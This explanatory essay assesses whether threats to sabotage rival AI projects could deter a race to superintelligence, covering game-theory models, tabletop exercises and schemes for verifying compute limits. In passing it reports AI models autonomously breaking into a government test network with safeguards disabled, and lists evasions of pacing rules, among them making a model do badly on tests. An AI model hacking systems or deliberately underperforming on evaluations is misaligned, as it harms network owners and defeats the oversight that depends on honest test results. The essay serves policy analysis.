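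So the raid probably slowed the technical work but greatly strengthened Iraq's political commitment. Its defenders can fairly say that Iraq never got the bomb, although it took a lost war and years of inspection to make sure. The equivalent danger for AI is that an attack on a company's data centre could turn a well-publicised commercial project into a secret military one.

Estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme varied widely from the start. A leaked preliminary assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was closer to two years. Inspectors are still shut out and the enriched uranium is unaccounted for, so there isn't enough evidence to settle the question. A state that had just bombed a data centre might also struggle to estimate the delay, because it would know that the building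 was destroyed but not where the copies of the model were.

Data centres differ from nuclear plants in an important way, because destroying one does not destroy the weights if someone has a copy on a disk elsewhere. It also leaves the researchers' knowledge intact. The owner loses the ability to train new models or run a great many copies of old ones. This might be a severe loss, because a developer could not quickly replace tens of thousands of advanced chips, and a determined enemy could attack the supply chain as well. But Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect developers to rebuild or move the work to surviving data centres, and methods for spreading one training run over many sites are improving. Abecassis adds that the chips are of different makes and belong to different operators, so one attack is unlikely to reach most of them.

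A developer could also build its data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is impractical because it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Expanding it tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult, and saboteurs would have years to attack the construction work. These are good reasons to think that nobody could harden a project quickly, but weaker reasons to think that a rich and frightened state would never do it, especially after someone had bombed its first attempt.

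Sabotage looks much better at delaying AI projects than at ending them. Abecassis has seen this pattern in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both down but stopped neither. Even missile strikes had not halted AI development in the games he had seen, though he admits the sample is small.

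Whether a delay is enough depends on what the saboteur fears. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If Beijing fears only that the Americans will reach superintelligence first, a six-month delay removes the American lead, provided the United States does not delay China too. If the saboteur fears that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, a delay only postpones the danger, unless governments use the extra months to reach an agreement or make the technology safer.

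### What AI hackers change

Cyberattacks are becoming cheaper, which could strengthen the threat. Zero Energy is a simulated company network and the hardest such test the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built. It has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

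According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Progress has been very fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network, and AISI recorded only 3 successes in 10 attempts.

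The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with such attacks. For most purposes, the missing safeguards make the result less alarming, but not when judging what governments could do, since a state with its own model can leave them out. Tests on real software and hardware show further limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the slightly older of the two successful models solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".

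The finding makes MAIM's threats more believable on the lower steps of the escalation ladder. A capable model and a few hundred dollars may soon be enough to break into a well-built network, which used to take a skilled team. More states could then spy on AI projects and interfere with them. But breaking into a network doesn't by itself stop a project. The developer would still have its saved copies, and its security team could use the same kind of model to find the holes first. The state it is most important for MAIM to restrain also has the best AI, so its rivals would be attacking with weaker models than the ones defending its networks.

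Easy intrusion might also make crises more confusing. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits. Anonymous sabotage can still deter, but the victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

### Would a government dare?

A state able to attack a rival's AI data centres might still be unwilling to. Most of the data centres belong to private companies, many also serve ordinary customers, and they stand on the territory of a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney regard escalation as the biggest problem for MAIM's credibility. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would carry an even greater risk of escalation. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

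Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that vague red lines work. If it discourages a rival from attacking the power grid, it presumably also discourages attacks on the data centres, and deterrence then favours the state that is racing.

A rough calculation brings these considerations together. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project really would end in disaster for the state that is considering an attack, *s* the chance that the attack would prevent this, and *r* the chance that it would start a nuclear war. A leader who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should attack only if

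*p* × *s* > *r*

With *p* at 20 per cent and *s* at 50 per cent, the attack is worth considering only if the risk of nuclear war is below 10 per cent. Poor intelligence lowers *p*, and every backup or spare data centre lowers *s*. So the difficulty of detecting and stopping a project also makes the rival less willing to attack, and the racing state can work this out too.

Cyberattacks have a lower *r* than missiles, which is why MAIM's supporters prefer them, but they probably have a lower *s* too. Stealing a rival's model may be less dangerous than either. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and a government that can copy its rival's work has less need to destroy it.

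Public attitudes are another obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the world now regards training an AI model as a normal business activity and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. For MAIM to work, those attitudes would have to be nearly reversed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance, not the one threatening sabotage. They expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. History gives them some support, but people came to accept nuclear deterrence after seeing what happened to Hiroshima. If it takes a comparable demonstration to change minds about superintelligence, the change may come too late to help.

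### Would the threat cost enough?

Even a threat that everyone believes can fail if the prize is large enough. In an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers a MAIM attack, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack.

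The two losses are equal only if the threat covers all AI work. If it covers only automated research, a state that complies can keep its data centres and go on selling AI services, both of which it might lose in an attack. A narrower red line therefore gives a state more to lose by crossing it, but is also harder to monitor.

Abecassis thinks that delay is too small a penalty to deter a state that believes its survival is at stake, so the deterring state would have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. He regards this as a serious loss because strategists often consider denial the more stable form of deterrence. The usual example of denial is arming an ally so that an invasion would fail, which hurts nobody unless the invasion happens. Under MAIM, however, a state has to attack something inside a rival's borders to deny it superintelligence, and the victim may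 not care much whether the attack counts as denial or punishment.

Governments may be more cautious than this suggests. Abecassis acknowledges that leaders dislike risk, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment, or of starting a war, could deter them even when a calculation favours the gamble. But he says they might gamble anyway, partly because neither the United States nor China is content with its present position. Private companies also do most of the work, so a government can join the race just by leaving them alone, without anyone in it deciding to cross a red line, and it may fear that any interference would ruin its chance of winning.

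### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much further back, to the production of advanced chips or to the concentration of enough of them in data centres to build the most advanced models. Chip factories and giant data centres take a long time to build and are difficult to hide. A state that saw the line crossed would also have longer to respond, because training and then automated research would still have to follow. Denial would become more realistic too, since a stolen or copied model is of limited use without the chips to run it at scale. He acknowledges that the world would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. His approach aims to forestall the technology altogether, whereas MAIM tries to let it develop and stop it near the end.

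The earlier line also has problems. Companies in both countries already operate very large data centres, so the rule would have to apply only to further growth or begin with an agreement to dismantle some existing ones. If better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs, as Arnold's DeepSeek example suggests they might, the permitted amount would have to keep falling. An earlier line may also make a state's threat less credible, even though violations would be easier to see. It is hard to imagine a president risking war over a chip factory because of what someone might do with the chips several years later. Abecassis himself asks why, apart from export controls, there has been no sign so far of threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, and he wants research into what would make the United States or China begin.

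Hendrycks and Khoja would reach earlier red lines by a different route. They would use the threat against automated research to win inspections, then use the inspections to enforce stricter limits. Abecassis would start with limits that states can already monitor fairly well without inspections, using satellites and trade records.

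## Would threats of sabotage prevent a race or start a war?

Oscar Delaney, one of the critics who expect developers to recover from sabotage, has put numbers on the whole sequence of events. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney splits the case for MAIM into three steps ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence):

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence (70 per cent).
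2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If both of those happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The figures are Delaney's own judgements after reviewing the arguments on each side. On the first step, for example, he expects Chinese spies to follow American progress closely, but notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. China may also notice too late if progress is too fast, or the United States may never gain a decisive lead if it is too slow.

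The same figures imply a roughly 42 per cent chance that China carries out a successful attack (0.7 × 0.6), and a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. The Americans would therefore refuse after about two in five successful attacks. They might simply move the work underground, but war also looks most likely in these cases.

Changing one step changes the total a good deal. Raising the first to 90 per cent gives 32 per cent overall, and halving either of the others gives 13 per cent. Delaney calls the steps "largely independent". They don't have to be independent to be multiplied, as long as each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But if they affect one another, it is misleading to change one figure and leave the others alone. As Delaney says, China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to hit back hard. Suppose the chance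 that the Americans give way is only 30 per cent, and China's caution therefore lowers the second step to 40 per cent. The total is then 8 per cent. If both steps are 80 per cent, it is 45 per cent. An American government that expected to back down might also decide not to race at all, in which case deterrence would have worked without an attack.

### When a worse disaster does not deter

Delaney's third step assumes that a state should be more willing to stop when the possible outcome is worse. David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that this caution can fail in an AI race. He presents his model, first circulated in December 2025, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026).

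Tan starts with a nuclear first strike. The strike costs *I* to mount. With probability *π* it destroys the enemy's whole arsenal and brings a gain of *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates, at a cost of *D*. A state that waits survives and gains nothing, so it should strike only if

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* > 0, or *V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*

Let *I* be 10 and *π* be 50 per cent. If the loss from retaliation would be 100, the prize has to be worth more than 120 to justify the strike. If the loss would be 1,000, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020. Hiding some missiles in submarines might cut *π* to 10 per cent, and with the loss still at 1,000, the prize would then have to be worth more than 9,100. A more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, as the theory of mutual assured destruction requires.

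Now suppose that two states are racing to launch a superintelligence. With probability *π* it stays under control and its owner gains *V*. Otherwise both states lose *D*. The state that launches first expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, as before. But if it waits, the rival launches, and the waiting state expects −(1 − *π*)*D*, because it would suffer the same disaster. The two *D* terms cancel, which leaves

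*V* > *I*/*π*

With the same numbers, a state should launch for any prize above 20, whether the disaster would cost 100 or 1,000. If the prize is worth 100 and the disaster costs 100, launching has an expected value of −10, but letting the rival launch has an expected value of −50. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which states launch at an expected loss. It runs from 20 to 120 when the disaster costs 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when it costs 1,000.

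This striking result depends on what happens when a state waits. In the nuclear formula, waiting means that nobody attacks. In the AI formula, it means that the rival is certain to launch. If neither launched, both would get zero, which is better than −10. Suppose the rival would launch only with probability *q*. The condition becomes

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*

and with a disaster costing 1,000, even a 10 per cent chance that the rival holds back raises the threshold from 20 to 120. An even chance raises it to 520. So the size of the disaster matters again as soon as there is a realistic prospect that the rival will wait.

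Tan also assumes that the two states are equally good at keeping control and that the winner takes nearly everything. Relaxing the first assumption can make things worse. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's has 40 per cent. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100, the state's threshold falls from 20 to zero. It launches to save the world from a less careful rival, and this motive grows with the severity of the disaster.

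Relaxing the second assumption helps. Researchers at RAND argued in July 2026 that even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. If the loser could expect 30 per cent of the prize, the threshold would rise from 20 to 50. If the loser could expect about 45 per cent, states would stop launching at an expected loss, which is why Tan favours treaties that share the gains.

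Tan's model does not include sabotage, but a believable threat of it would lower *q* and add a penalty that only the launching state bears. Tan shows that such a penalty restores caution. The penalty he considers is a large deposit that a state would forfeit if it launched a system without independent safety certification. A MAIM attack could have a similar effect if it came before the launch.

### When would states hold back?

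Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model from RAND by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger of losing control outweighs the advantage of being first. The states in the RAND model choose before the race begins, whereas those in Tan's model are already racing.

Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), examines a series of games between the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the two economies grow fastest if the states cooperate, but each state does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. With invented payoffs, for example, each state might get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both choose sabotage. If only one chooses sabotage, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

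Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, because the prospect of future rounds encourages cooperation in many textbook games. It may not do so here because a state facing a decisive defeat can't count on another round.

Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. In the invented example, both states now lose 2 whenever either commits sabotage. Against a cooperative rival, a state then gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by sabotage, so cooperation can last. Against a saboteur, it gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by sabotage, so mutual sabotage can last too. In this model, the two states need to escape mutual sabotage, whereas MAIM's supporters think the threat of sabotage prevents it.

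Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the most detailed case that self-interest could favour a moratorium. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause. In their model, two players, a front-runner state and a laggard state, each choose whether to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1. When the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. In a catastrophe, both players lose *C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

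Take two equally strong states and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues examine. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe victory. By their formulas, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent. Pausing is still better if

0.5 > 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

which means that *C* must be above about 1.6. In other words, a catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Above about 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races. Between the two figures, a state should do whatever it expects its rival to do, so the outcome depends on trust. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both figures. So does more uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence, and doubling it brings them down to about 0.8 and 2.2.

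If the states are unequal and the front-runner has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should pause when the laggard races once *C* is above about 1, because it has little to gain by taking risks. The laggard should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.7, so on these assumptions it is the state that most needs restraint.

The moratorium model differs from Tan's mainly in what a state achieves by holding back. In Tan's model it achieves nothing, because the rival launches anyway with the same risk. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses while an equally strong rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of finishing first, with a safe system, so its restraint makes everyone safer. But the model favours pausing, because it assumes that a pause removes the risk entirely and that somebody still wins the prize. If nobody won anything during a moratorium, a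 catastrophe would have to be nearly six times as bad as victory is good before a state preferred to pause.

Roussel and colleagues admit that the conditions for a moratorium look limited today, but they think governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. Their evidence includes opinion polls, statements by scientists, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and that year's international summit at Bletchley Park. This evidence shows growing concern, but it reveals little about how Chinese or American leaders weigh catastrophe against victory. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The law scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) also conclude, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

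### What happened in exercises

Models like these leave out pride, confusion and bad advice, but tabletop exercises include some of these factors. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one called Intelligence Rising. Its developers report that the companies generally end up in a race, assuring governments that they take safety seriously while often neglecting it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. This gives some support both to the claim that states would try to stop a rival and to the fear that they would go beyond computer viruses to do it.

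In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Michael Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation he helped to organise, with an American and a Chinese team. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese saw preparations for combat. MAIM's escalation ladder depends on a rival recognising a limited attack as limited, so the result is discouraging, although it comes from a single game.

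RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that participants receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign of where AI is heading. They then work out what it means, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. These exercises can reveal options that planners had overlooked and disagreements they did not know they had. They are poor evidence of how likely a war is, because the designers decide in advance how fast AI improves and how well sabotage works, few games are played, and someone playing a president does not face the losses a real one would risk.

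Most of these discussions treat China as the saboteur, but the roles could be reversed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's progress.

### Is MAIM the danger, or the race?

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that MAIM would make war more likely. No government could be sure when a rival's project had become critical, so each would watch the other with near paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. They call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

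They also doubt that either government could carry out its threat. Michael Mazarr, whose work on deterrence Abecassis used for his seven conditions, restates the argument in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr). He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. And a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could probably prevent the attack. This gives the racing state a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike early.

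The two criticisms are in tension, because a threat that nobody believes should not make anyone quick to attack. Both criticisms can be right only if governments doubt their own ability to stop a rival but still fear that the rival will attack them, which is quite possible.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They even say that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An agreed ladder of milder steps would at least give it something else to try first.

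The strength of this answer depends on what leaders would do if nobody promoted MAIM. Mazarr reports that neither side seems to think in these terms yet. American officials assume that they can stay ahead, and most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If that is right, publicising MAIM could create the fear that it is supposed to manage. Delaney's list of policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race includes making China more worried about superintelligence.

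But the present calm could end quickly. Mazarr accepts that a single profound breakthrough might change leaders' minds. A frightened government with no plans would then have to improvise, so Delaney suggests preparing contingency plans that would give leaders better options if they suddenly decided to halt a rival's project. Preparing these plans makes sense even for people who hope no government ever adopts MAIM.

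### Being able to survive a surprise

Hidden submarines made it safer for the nuclear powers to wait, and several RAND researchers want to do something similar for AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid disaster as AI develops, whatever course it takes, and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

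This conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters want the largest data centres to remain vulnerable. Delaney argues that someone who wants MAIM to work should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Someone who prefers an American lead should instead harden the data centres, spread training over many sites and threaten severe retaliation. Beijing might see this second set of measures as preparation for a bid for dominance, even if Washington had adopted them only for protection.

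Mazarr tries to reduce that suspicion by adding promises. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its infrastructure and population against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks they could be a basis for further measures. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the two governments are at least talking about AI, which was one of the topics for President Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026.

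Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and will need years of testing and manufacturing before it changes the balance of power. In that case, no state could suddenly dominate the rest, so a state would risk little by pledging not to attack. If automated research instead turned a small lead into an overwhelming one within months, a state that had kept its pledge might regret it. The plan also has some internal tension, because two countries that each invest enough never to fall behind are still racing.

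### Promising not to abuse a lead

A rival might also tolerate an American lead if it believed that the United States would not use it to destroy or subjugate other countries. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They point out that the promise need not be completely convincing. A rival may be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would abuse it. If the rival puts each chance at 50 per cent, it estimates a 12.5 per cent risk of being destroyed or subjugated. Halving the chance of abuse would halve that risk, which might be enough to make a preventive war look like the worse option.

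The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. AI might make the United States so powerful that penalties which now seem large would no longer matter. Leaders also change, and even the same leader may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

These problems rule out some of the usual ways of proving good intentions. Spending a lot of money to show restraint would prove little, because a government that planned to abuse its lead would have even more reason to spend it, to avoid a preventive attack until it was strong enough. A public promise would be somewhat more convincing, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained by it, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

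Congress could tighten its control over the use of force, which would make a sudden attack politically harder. But presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025, and each time the government maintained that it did not need Congress's approval.

A more unusual idea is for the United States to house many of its AI chips as collateral in a country it does not control, and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them. Unlike money already spent, the chips would be lost only if the United States broke its promise not to attack. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a state with a superintelligence might hardly miss the chips, or might take them back by force. They also think it very unlikely that Washington would accept this today.

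The strongest promise would be one that the United States could not break. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how an AI should behave, and train the AI to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. But such training is unreliable, and anyone with the weights can undo it for little money. The AI might also help to build a successor without the restriction, or make scientific discoveries that lead to the same weapons. Even if developers solved these problems, rivals would need evidence that every powerful American system they knew about had the restriction, and that there were no hidden ones.

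## What limits could inspectors check?

Compliance is easier to show for some rules than for others. Inspectors can't measure an AI's ability the way they weigh plutonium, so people who design AI agreements usually limit something related to ability, such as the size of a training run or the share of a company's chips used for research. Every such limit leaves developers some room to follow the rule while defeating its purpose.

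Interest in these rules grew quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately delaying when somebody builds AI of a given ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and several independent researchers had proposed ways to pace development.

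| Rule | What inspectors must observe | How to obey it and defeat its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips switched off | Power use at known sites | Use chips at a hidden site |
| Inference only | That no weights change, and what the answers are for | Produce training data or research as "inference" |
| Compute threshold | FLOP in each training run | Use better algorithms, or do more work before and after training |
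| Cap on research compute | The purpose of every large job | Relabel research, or do it on someone else's chips |
| Waiting period | Which model does which internal job | Advance in small steps |
| Perplexity limit | An unfinished model's predictions of unseen text | Spoil the score, or improve the later training |
| Ability limit | The finished model's test results | Make the model do badly on tests |

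### Switched off, inference only, or limited training

A rule that chips must be switched off is the easiest to check. An idle data centre draws little power and gives off little heat, so inspectors would hardly need to go inside. But the rule would also end every AI service people now use.

An inference-only rule would allow services that run existing models but prohibit training new ones. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its 2024 study of verification, so inspectors would need evidence beyond the owner's assurance that the chips aren't being used for training. They could look for signs of large training runs, such as heavy data traffic between chips. MIRI also suggests developing chips that can only do inference.

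Deciding what should count as inference is harder. When a developer improves a model by having it attempt programming problems, the attempts are inference, and only the adjustment of the weights afterwards is training. A company could produce millions of attempts in an "inference-only" data centre and send the successful ones to a much smaller site for the training. AI systems working as researchers to design a better model would also be doing inference most of the time. The rule would therefore have to restrict how the outputs are used, which inspectors could not learn just from the kind of arithmetic the chips were doing.

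Most recent proposals allow some training and try to limit it.

### A cap on the size of a training run

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

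These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat either training run. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model.

A compute threshold has one great advantage for an inspector. The number of chips, their speed and the time available put a ceiling on what anyone could have trained:

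largest possible run = chips × operations per second × seconds

The draft therefore bans any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an unmonitored owner could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

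The trouble is that a fixed amount of compute buys a better model every year. If algorithms and data improve so that the same result takes *g* times less compute each year, a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall after *t* years to

10²⁴ / *g*ᵗ

to hold ability constant. With a threefold improvement each year, chosen only for illustration, it would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, which is almost down to the level where monitoring begins. If governments left it alone, a lawful run after those four years would be worth 81 times as much as one at the start. The draft lets them change the thresholds, but they would have to agree on each reduction, and each would outlaw work that had been legal the day before.

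Developers can also stay under a limit on training by doing some of the work as inference. Suppose a company uses an existing model with a trillion weights to write 10 trillion pieces of text. At two operations per weight for each piece, this inference takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company then trains a model with 20 billion weights on the best 8 trillion pieces. At six operations per weight for each piece, the training takes 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit, although the whole project used more than 20 times as much. A rule could count the preparation too, but inspectors would then have to trace where training data came from. A cap on training also doesn't limit how long a finished model works on each problem, and working longer can improve its results.

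A fixed compute threshold can become outdated. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, uses the same figure. In a December 2026 essay, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year fell below it, many of them far below, including some that advanced the state of the art (reported in Chinese by 凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, but his figures suggest that a threshold on single training runs is a poor way to limit compute.

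The MIRI draft would restrict research into better algorithms, and interviews and whistleblowers would help to expose violations. The compute limit depends on this restriction, but compliance is much harder to check than the number of chips in a building, because a useful idea may need only a few experiments and a conversation. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. They also accepted that the political will did not exist.

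### Accounting for what the chips do

Another approach lets companies keep their chips but limits how many they can use to make AI more capable. It relies on verified compute allocation disclosures, in which a company regularly reports how it uses its compute and an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips needs something like this. A company can evade almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, or by doing it on monitored chips and calling it something else. Inspectors therefore have to establish both that the declared uses are true and that there are no undeclared ones, as the IAEA learned with uranium in Iraq.

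A week later Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen published a detailed plan. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), it has four steps:

1. The company logs every job, with the hours of chip time, the type of chip and who ran it. For research the log also records the code and data, and for inference it records which model answered and whether the output feeds into training.
2. The company converts its different chips into a common unit, estimates how many are idle, and sorts the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that do not. AI systems do part of the sorting and people do the rest.
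3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects from the harmless category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

In their example, a company that is not pacing spends 66 per cent of its compute on capabilities work, made up of 64 per cent on research and 2 per cent on serving customers whose conversations it later uses for training. Other customers get 19 per cent, classifiers that look for misuse 4 per cent, and other research 4 per cent, while 7 per cent is idle. Under pacing, capabilities work falls to 20 per cent and customers get 51 per cent. The company can keep earning money from the freed chips, which makes the plan easier to accept than a shutdown.

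A limit on research's share of a company's compute allows more research as the company buys chips. If total compute grows 3.3-fold, 20 per cent of the new total equals 66 per cent of the old one. To keep research from speeding up again, the rule would have to lower the permitted share as the company bought chips, or cap the amount of compute used for research.

Companies and inspectors could also disagree about which activities count as capabilities work. Training a larger model clearly improves capabilities, but a safety experiment may also teach a company how to improve them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that slows progress even when companies reframe their work to escape it. Counting everything a company does would achieve this, but would leave no compute for safety research or for customers.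 They therefore accept some exemptions, but would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than make the opposite mistake. They would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if these prove too hard to judge.

Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on their own scheme. They are especially concerned about research on outside compute, which the company's log would miss, and about capabilities work that the company files under another heading. Both can happen without anyone lying deliberately. Once a team's share of chips depends on how its work is labeled, people will find reasons to prefer the convenient label. Customer traffic is also hard to check. The company keeps no transcripts under some customers' contracts, so the log shows how much text passed through but not what it was about.

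Random sampling helps with mislabelling. If a fraction *m* of the compute in the harmless category is really capabilities research, a sample of 30 projects includes at least one such project with probability

1 − (1 − *m*)³⁰

The chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project is 96 per cent when a tenth of the category is mislabelled and 45 per cent when a fiftieth is. Even a company that mislabelled only a fiftieth would almost certainly have a suspicious project drawn if it continued for several months. But somebody would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

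Dean and Larsen concede that their basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. No auditor has yet shown this in practice. If the 6 per cent refers to all of a company's compute, a company that declares 20 per cent might be using 26, which is nearly a third more but far below 66. The same error would matter more under a tighter rule. Under a cap of 10 per cent, which Lifland gives as an example, a company could do 60 per cent more research than allowed.

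### Making a new model wait

Amodei would rather slow down the use of AI to build better AI than impose a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a US law with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, wider powers to pace development, and a speed limit on self-improvement. The speed limit is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next ones. A government agency could lengthen the period.

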